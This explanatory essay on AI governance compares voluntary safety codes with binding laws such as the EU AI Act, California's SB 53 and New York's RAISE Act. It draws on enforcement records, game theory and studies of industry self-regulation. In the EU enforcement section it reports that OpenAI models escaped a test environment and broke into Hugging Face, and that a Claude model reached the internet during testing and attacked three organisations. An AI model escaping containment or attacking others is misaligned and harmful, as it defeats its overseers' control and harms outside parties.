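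The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to its model, according to a German article on the Commission's threat to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026). Before it orders a company to act, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue. The company can offer commitments during that dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable within a single case.

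On 24 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies, according to Cornelißen. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

Two incidents from that summer became the first serious test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests instead.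 In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on 6 December that unnamed people had told Bloomberg the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, it had used the mildest of them against the two companies and had fined neither.

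### California and New York: companies write the promise and the state enforces it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

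These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it decides whether to release a model. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

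Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act protects certain employees who report dangers. It also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company that just exceeds the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

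The act sets the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This is the closest equivalent in the act to leaving a voluntary code, but it does not excuse past breaches.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard such promises can be to interpret. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber-attack capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A watchdog can publicise an alleged breach but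 cannot sue under the act, so the attorney general decides whether such a dispute goes to court.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

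Both laws are under threat from federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. An act became harder to pass in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers. Any pre-emption bill in the new Congress will need their support, and they may well ask for federal safety duties in return. The administration's own accord with AI companies, signed in September 2026, is voluntary and does not displace state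 law.

### One missing safety test under each set of rules

Suppose a developer promises in writing that outside testers will spend two weeks before each release trying to get the new model to help with cyber attacks. A rival is about to launch a product, so the developer skips the testing and releases its model. The developer is large enough for every law below to apply, and its promise appears in whichever document each instrument calls for.

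| Instrument | Could the developer have stayed out? | Who finds out? | What happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | Yes | Probably nobody, unless an employee or journalist reveals it | Nothing under the code |
| Hiroshima code | Yes | Perhaps a reader who compares the developer's OECD report with its other publications | Nothing under the code; the OECD does not verify reports |
| EU code and AI Act | From the code, yes; from the Act, only by keeping the model off the EU market | The AI Office, if it examines the model report, demands documents or tests the model | The Commission can order testing, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of turnover |
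| California's SB 53 | No | A reader who compares the release report with the framework, or an employee who reports it | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Much the same people, plus the new state office | The state can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

If the developer had never promised to use outside testers, it would not have broken California law, provided that its framework described some approach to outside evaluation and it followed that approach. In the EU, a developer of a systemic-risk model must carry out adversarial testing whatever it has promised, although it may be able to show that its own staff did enough. If the developer skipped the tests but told customers it had done them, it could also be liable under ordinary laws against misleading advertising, even in Canada.

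The binding rules affect what happens after a discovery much more than they affect the chance of one. In most rows, the developer's own staff are the first to know. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). An open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter similarly criticises the Act for resting its most demanding duties on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

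That would take staff, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new team in Brussels at 38 officials. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has also tried to get information from outside the companies' official channels. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Canada's code has none of these, so it gives an employee who knew about the skipped tests no official to tell.

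### What binding rules cost

Harder rules also have disadvantages, and Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that states, firms and activists often prefer softer ones. The most obvious disadvantage is delay. Canada produced its code within about two months of opening a consultation, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sent its first formal requests to model developers more than five years later, in August 2026. Even the EU's optional code came out late, on 10 July 2025 instead of 2 May, which left companies about three weeks to study it before the duties began (Jackson, 2025, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*).

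The EU has also postponed a large part of the Act. The strict duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Job applicants will therefore get this protection more than six and a half years after the Act was first proposed. Many national governments also missed a deadline in August 2025 to tell the Commission who their single point of contact for enforcement was. The Yicai article reports that only eight member states had done so by March 2026.

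The postponement did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models, so the EU now enforces its rules on the newest part of the technology before most of its rules on high-risk uses. It was also unfair to firms that had prepared on time, because they paid for compliance work long before competitors that had waited.

Compliance takes work even for a company that already behaves well. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the AI Office expected them, by August 2026, to have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose and as a systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. A company the size of Google can assign a department to this, while a start-up may have to take engineers off other work. California dealt with the problem by reserving its strictest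 duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but this lets a small company with a dangerous model escape most of them.

Technology can also make a statute outdated, as ChatGPT did to the first draft of the AI Act. The incidents of 2026 exposed another gap. The Act regulates models that companies put on the market and exempts research activities, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models caused damage during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape at that stage, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Nobody will know whether that argument works until the Commission tries it and, probably, a court rules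 on it.

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to write into law, but they can become outdated in the same way, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A company that trained a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside SB 53 altogether. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them.

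## The arguments for and against starting with a voluntary code

The case for voluntary codes starts with speed. A government can publish a code within months, while a law can take years. Opponents argue that companies will abandon a code once it becomes expensive to follow, and that the code may also delay the law. The dispute is much older than AI, and researchers have studied parts of it in the chemical industry, nuclear power and social media.

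### The case for a code first

The argument runs as follows:

1. Legislation takes years, while AI changes within months.
2. Regulators do not yet know which safety measures work.
3. The companies that build the models know more.
4. A voluntary code lets companies try measures out before anyone makes them permanent.
5. Legislators can then turn the measures that work into law.

Vestager in Brussels and Champagne in Ottawa both argued for starting with a voluntary code because legislation is slow, which few people deny. Environmental officials like voluntary pollution programmes for a similar reason, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), since they can start one without an act of Congress. A critic can reply that slow legislation is a reason to start drafting sooner. If a law takes four years, a government that starts drafting today will have one in four years, while one that first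 spends two years watching a code will have one in six. Supporters can answer that a government can do both at once, as Canada tried to. That meets the objection but narrows the claim, because the code then only fills the gap during drafting and is no reason to delay it.

The claim that regulators do not know what works is half of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. It is true of only some measures. Regulators do not need years of trials to know that a company should report a serious accident or protect its model from theft. A legislature can also make companies disclose their safety work without telling them how to do it, which is roughly what California did. Supporters of a voluntary code have a stronger case on safety tests. A statutory list of tests from 2023 would have covered only the dangers that people had thought of by then, and updating it might have taken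 another act.

Governments have acted on the belief that AI developers know more than officials about their models. Canada's officials drew up their code with industry, and California leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks. Developers do know more, but even their own tests miss some of what the models can do. They may also prefer not to share what they know. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, point out that regulators struggle to judge a company's internal monitoring because they can't see most of it. Supporters of a voluntary code can answer this objection by including outside testing in the code, and they would still want developers' help in writing it.

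Anthropic, for example, believes in trying measures out. It published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, has revised it repeatedly since, and says risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Wang and colleagues, who criticise the White House commitments in other respects, agree that voluntary measures let companies pilot different approaches and aim at something other than avoiding legal risk. But a trial teaches very little if nobody records the results. Canada's code does not require signatories to report, so the government cannot learn from it which of the eighteen measures worked. Reporting requirements would help. The EU's voluntary code on disinformation, for example, required online platforms to report in a standard format. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by Democracy Reporting International,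 a non-profit that has itself signed the code, says those reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for platform data and how many the platforms had rejected.

Supporters disagree about the last step, from code to law. Many safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards ready once a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Participants in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed whether the original plan was for such commitments to shape later policy or only for companies to keep them. Legislatures don't have to take the last step. Canada's never did, but a little over two years after Anthropic published its framework, California law required every large frontier developer to have one. These two cases are too few to show how often a code leads to a law, and critics think that having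 a code makes a law less likely.

### The case against

The critics' argument is shorter:

1. Safety measures cost money and time.
2. A company that skips them gains on a rival that does not.
3. Companies therefore keep a code only while keeping it is cheap.
4. Meanwhile, having a code weakens the pressure for a law.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways industry self-regulation can go wrong. Adverse selection means that bad performers join to hide among good ones. Moral hazard means that members sign the code but don't follow it. Free riding means that a company benefits from the industry's improved reputation while others pay for it.

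A code is needed for safety measures that cost a company more than they bring in. Some measures pay for themselves, which is an objection to the claim about cost. For example, a test that finds a fault before release can save a developer from an expensive withdrawal, and a code can make such tests better known. But a company that knows about a profitable measure will probably adopt it without a code.

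Critics who argue that voluntary commitments give rivals an advantage can now quote an AI company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each loses by holding back alone.

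Defenders of codes can answer that customers will reward careful companies. For this to happen, customers must be able to tell which companies are careful, and a code can make that harder because every signatory gets the same badge. Malhotra (2019), a political economist, also mentions evidence that consumers care about price and little about corporate responsibility. This argument is stronger when the customer is a bank or hospital that can demand test results in its contract.

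A company can also protect itself by making its promise conditional on what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Conditional promises are easier to keep and therefore more believable, but they are fragile because if one company withdraws, all the others can be released from their promises.

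The evidence that codes weaken the pressure for laws comes from experiments. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described a voluntary effort by the industry and asked again. The effort was either deep (70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all companies or half of them took part. In simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 4% when every company made a deep effort, and even a shallow effort by every company cut it to 16%. People cared more about how many companies joined than about how much they did.

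These results come from survey questions about subjects like packaging, and legislatures respond to much besides public opinion. The effect was strongest when a whole industry joined, so it should be weak for Canada's code, which most of the leading developers never signed. It is more worrying for the White House commitments, which nearly all the big American companies joined. The EU and California both legislated after companies had made voluntary promises, although nobody can tell whether they would have acted sooner without those promises. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper, partly supports both sides. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

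### Two developers and one test

An invented example shows why signing a voluntary code may not change what developers do. Two developers, A and B, each earn 100 from a new model. Testing it properly costs 10. If only one developer skips testing, it can launch earlier and take 15 of the other's earnings. Untested models cause accidents, so each developer that skips testing reduces both developers' expected earnings by 8 each, for instance because customers lose trust in the whole industry.

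| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 90, B gets 90 | A gets 67, B gets 107 |
| **A skips** | A gets 107, B gets 67 | A gets 84, B gets 84 |

If both test, each has 100 − 10 = 90. If only A skips, A has 100 + 15 − 8 = 107, and B has 100 − 10 − 15 − 8 = 67. If both skip, each has 100 − 8 − 8 = 84.

If B tests, A gets 107 by skipping and 90 by testing. If B skips, A gets 84 by skipping and 67 by testing. Skipping is better for A by 17 in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both skip and get 84 each, when they could have had 90 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a code with no penalties doesn't change any number in the table, so each developer still does better by skipping.

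With a penalty in place, a developer will test if it expects to lose more than 17 by skipping. If an authority catches only one skipper in four, the fine has to be more than 68, because a quarter of 68 is 17. If it catches all of them, a fine of 18 is enough, so better inspection can replace a larger fine. If these figures are in millions of dollars, the one-in-four case requires a fine of over $68 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Real developers also worry about their reputations and private lawsuits, but California's fine alone looks too small to change a decision of this size.

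The threat of a law can deter developers from skipping tests, just as a fine can. Suppose legislators will pass a strict law if either developer skips testing, and the law would cost each of them 20. A developer whose rival tests now gets 90 by testing and 107 − 20 = 87 by skipping, so it tests. But the threat has to be credible. If the developers think there is only an even chance that legislators will act, the law would have to cost them more than 34 each to deter skipping.

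Unlike a fine, this threat also stops working once one developer has skipped testing. If B has already skipped, the law is coming whatever A does, so A gets 84 − 20 = 64 by skipping as well but only 67 − 20 = 47 by testing. The threat can therefore keep both developers complying, but to repair a code that one of them has already broken, legislators would have to impose the cost only on whoever skipped.

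Both developers ought to welcome a law that only required them to test, because it would move each of them from 84 to 90. This fits what the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said about needing regulators, although companies that ask for regulation in general often oppose specific bills.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between AI developers. In the model, punishing every developer that takes risks could produce bad outcomes through over-regulation. The paper proposes instead that developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge, and that only those that break it be punished. This approach did well in every version of a short race that the paper considered. The result supports voluntary signing only when it is combined with sanctions, which Canada's code lacks.

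The two-developer example covers a single release, but real companies release models repeatedly. Suppose each developer tests for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other has cheated. A developer that cheats then gains 17 once but loses 6 on every later release, so it is worse off after three more releases. That could sustain a code without government enforcement, provided that each company can see whether its rival really tested, which is usually the hard part.

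The example also counts only the developers' own losses. If accidents hurt other people too, testing is worth more to society than to the companies, and even two developers that cooperate perfectly may do too little of it. The example assumes that the test works and that everyone knows its price. Real races involve more than two developers, some of them in countries where the threatened law would not apply.

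### What happened in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is probably the best-studied programme of this kind. The American chemical industry created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against chemical companies. The industry's main trade association required all its members to take part. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices. They prescribed procedures but let companies set their own pollution targets. Each member assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

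King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Well-known firms were more likely to be members. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

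Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not help. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace.

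Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found worse results in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study that followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of joining from differences in the kind of firm that joins. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, in a period when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that taking part improved plants' accident records. One possible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own workers and factory, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, members followed the parts of the code that benefited them, as the critics would expect.

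The programme did change. In the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its defenders said the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which studies how that requirement affected accidents.

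Canada's AI code resembles the early version of Responsible Care quite closely. Both list procedures without setting results, leave companies to judge themselves and have no way to remove anyone. Competition law also often limits how far rival companies can punish each other for breaking an agreement, so AI developers could not easily create their own sanctions. However, only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they may find it easier to watch each other than hundreds of chemical firms did. The biggest difference is that AI has no public record comparable to the emissions reports that the law already required from factories. King and Lenox could identify the companies that lagged behind only because of those reports. Without similar data, an AI programme that failed in the same way might look like a success for years.

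### Programmes with a regulator behind them

Self-regulation worked better in American nuclear power. Plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees also stressed the role of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". On two occasions the institute gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then inspected the plant. In one case it ordered a shutdown, which corresponds to the penalty for the company that skipped in the two-developer example.

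King later generalised the point in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. In his view, effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

Toffel and Short studied a different kind of backing, the US Environmental Protection Agency's offer of lower penalties to sites that monitor themselves systematically and report their own violations. Under the Clean Air Act, sites that agreed to do so went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and inspectors visited them less. But the improvement came from sites that already had clean records, and the researchers found no such effect at sites with a history of violations. In a follow-up, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*,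 Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations with poor records were also less likely to carry out their promises to regulate themselves. The researchers concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement by deterrence.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that there are few companies and one disaster could damage all of them. But regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so a plant that spent an extra month on safety did not lose its customers to a faster one. AI developers have no such protection. They also face no regulator with decades of inspection experience. The EU's AI Office is new to its powers, and companies can only guess how ready it is to use them. The findings on pollution also suggest that the companies that improve under a light regime tend to be those already behaving well, while the public mainly needs protection from the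 others.

### A voluntary code that gained legal backing

The EU's code on disinformation comes closest to the sequence that supporters recommend. The first version dates from 2018 and a stronger one from 2022. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, a binding law on online platforms, with effect from 1 July. Signing is still optional.

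The voluntary phase went badly. Desmarais (2025), in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says*, reported that the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, had assessed the first half of 2024 and concluded that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were not doing enough. Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, compared the platforms' own reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. Across 50 agreements with the companies, the fact-checkers rated Meta and Google "good" or "fair" on average and TikTok "poor" or "very poor". They rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people. Botan calls the cooperation more performative than substantive and favours a gradual move to mandatory rules. The fact-checkers have an interest in that outcome, but the platforms'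 own reports do leave out the data they complain about not having.

Platforms then dropped many of their promises as the code moved closer to law. Democracy Reporting International counted 132 measures that a service could sign up to. The average service had accepted 76.8 of them in 2022 but only 52.8 in January 2025, a fall of 31%. Promises to support fact-checking fell by 64%. LinkedIn went from 99 measures to 47 and TikTok from 114 to 72, while Facebook fell only from 112 to 96. TikTok said it would keep some of its fact-checking promises only if similar services did the same. X, formerly Twitter, had left the code after Elon Musk bought the company.

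Some companies cut promises about political advertising because they had banned it and saw little use in them. The platforms published their new lists in the same month that Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and a new US administration took office. That timing gives some support to the view that the platforms had only ever meant the promises that took no effort to keep, but politics had changed as well.

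The promises that survived became harder to ignore, because independent auditors now check them every year and a platform has a month to deal with an auditor's recommendations. A platform that stays out must show that its own measures work at least as well, and refusing without a good explanation may count against it under the act. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) announced the first reports under the new arrangement. The reports cover only six months, and companies wrote them about themselves, so it is too early to say whether the smaller set of promises achieves more than the larger one did. Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs the research group EU DisinfoLab, was not hopeful. He told Jahangir (2025), in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, that Brussels had been repeating the same cycle of codes, audits and improved codes for eight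 years.

AI companies would have the same reason to remove commitments before an audit. In the EU, the AI Act limits the damage because a company that abandons the code still has its legal duties. Canada has no such statute. If it gave its 2023 code legal backing but let companies choose their own measures, the outside audit would probably be among the first they dropped.

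## Whether AI companies kept their promises

When an AI company says it has kept a safety promise, it may mean that it published a policy, that the policy covers everything it promised, that its staff follow the policy, or that it kept the policy in place after following it became expensive. People call all of these "compliance", but a company can do one without doing another.

The evidence needed to check a promise also varies. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a policy. Judging whether the policy covers the original promise requires comparing the two line by line and deciding whether vague wording counts. Finding out whether staff follow the policy requires internal records, an employee who is willing to talk, or an accident that reveals what staff did. Nobody can tell whether a promise will last until keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. Researchers have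 mostly studied publication and coverage because that evidence is public.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024. All 16 companies made essentially the same eight commitments, and Wang and colleagues scored each company on how far it could show that it had kept them.

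| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Red-team models before release, using staff and outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 64% |
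| Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.

The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, each quoting the commitments, for a total of 480 judgements. For example, they split the promise on weights into three questions, asking whether the company stores weights securely, has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limits access to people who need it. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Where a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

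Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. The whole team settled the disagreements, and blames much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. A company can easily persuade itself that it has done enough if two careful readers with the same documents disagree about one answer in four.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, or four questions, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

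Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average score of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models had nothing to mark and got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the result for any other commitment. Apple was the only company to score zero.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because Palantir scores zero in their text and full marks in their chart. Ten other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, score zero in both.

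Results varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

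### What a low score shows

A score of zero on a question means that the researchers searched for proof in company documents and found none. The company may have ignored its promise, kept it without telling anyone, or described its work too vaguely to earn the mark.

The low average for model-weight security is weak evidence that companies leave their weights unprotected, because they never promised to publish detailed descriptions of their defences, and doing so could help a thief. The low average does suggest that the public could not tell whether companies were protecting their weights, almost a year and a half after the first of them had promised to. The need for secrecy only partly excuses this, because at least one company satisfied each of the three security questions with public documents.

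Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish their results, so a company that tested its model thoroughly but kept the results private did not keep its promise. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations of their flagship models. Some of the other eleven could argue that the commitments did not cover their models, since they applied only above a certain level of capability. Wang and colleagues scored every flagship model regardless of capability.

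High scores also need caution because a point usually rests on the company's own description of what it did. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did reject some companies' claims. Salesforce said its reward scheme for finding security flaws met the commitment on outside reporting, but it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

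These scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the leading developers founded that July, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the gaps mostly reflect differences that existed before the companies signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment and what they changed because of it, but the White House never asked for such a report.

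### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, dealt with part of this problem by making publication the main promise. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, shows what a framework had to contain:

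1. The company sets thresholds, the points at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. It must explain how it chose them, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
2. It explains how it will find and apply mitigations, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights, to keep the risks below the thresholds.
3. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the limit.
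4. If no mitigation can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The developer adds a filter that blocks such questions, then tests whether people can get around it. The developer may release the model if they can't, but has promised to stop if they can and no better filter exists.

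Each company makes all these judgements itself. The text encourages it to take advice from its home government on thresholds "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks, "if at all". A provision that became important in 2026 allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

The signatories also affirmed a list of current good practices that matches the eight White House commitments almost item by item. Organisations outside the United States therefore made much the same promises, including Naver, Samsung, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

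The UK government's press release on the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, emphasised the promise not to deploy. In it, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise but said regulation would have to accompany it.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, has kept a list of the frameworks. Companies rushed to publish them around the time of the Paris summit. METR (2025) analysed nine more policies that March, bringing its total to 12. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how well the original 16 signatories had kept their promises.

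| What the company had published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, and xAI (a draft) |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the 16 original signatories had therefore produced something that METR counted as a framework, or nine without xAI's draft. The other two frameworks on METR's list came from Nvidia and Magic, an American start-up. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline. METR lists two Chinese signatories from outside the original group, 01.AI and MiniMax, and neither had published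 anything.

In the UK government's press release, Inflection AI co-founder Reid Hoffman said the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called robust safety measures "imperative". A later copy of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still lists the same six signatories as having no framework. In March 2026, GovAI counted 12 companies with a framework, the same number METR had counted a year earlier.

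The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a safety framework, almost 16 months after the deadline. Nobody penalised them or removed them from the list of signatories.

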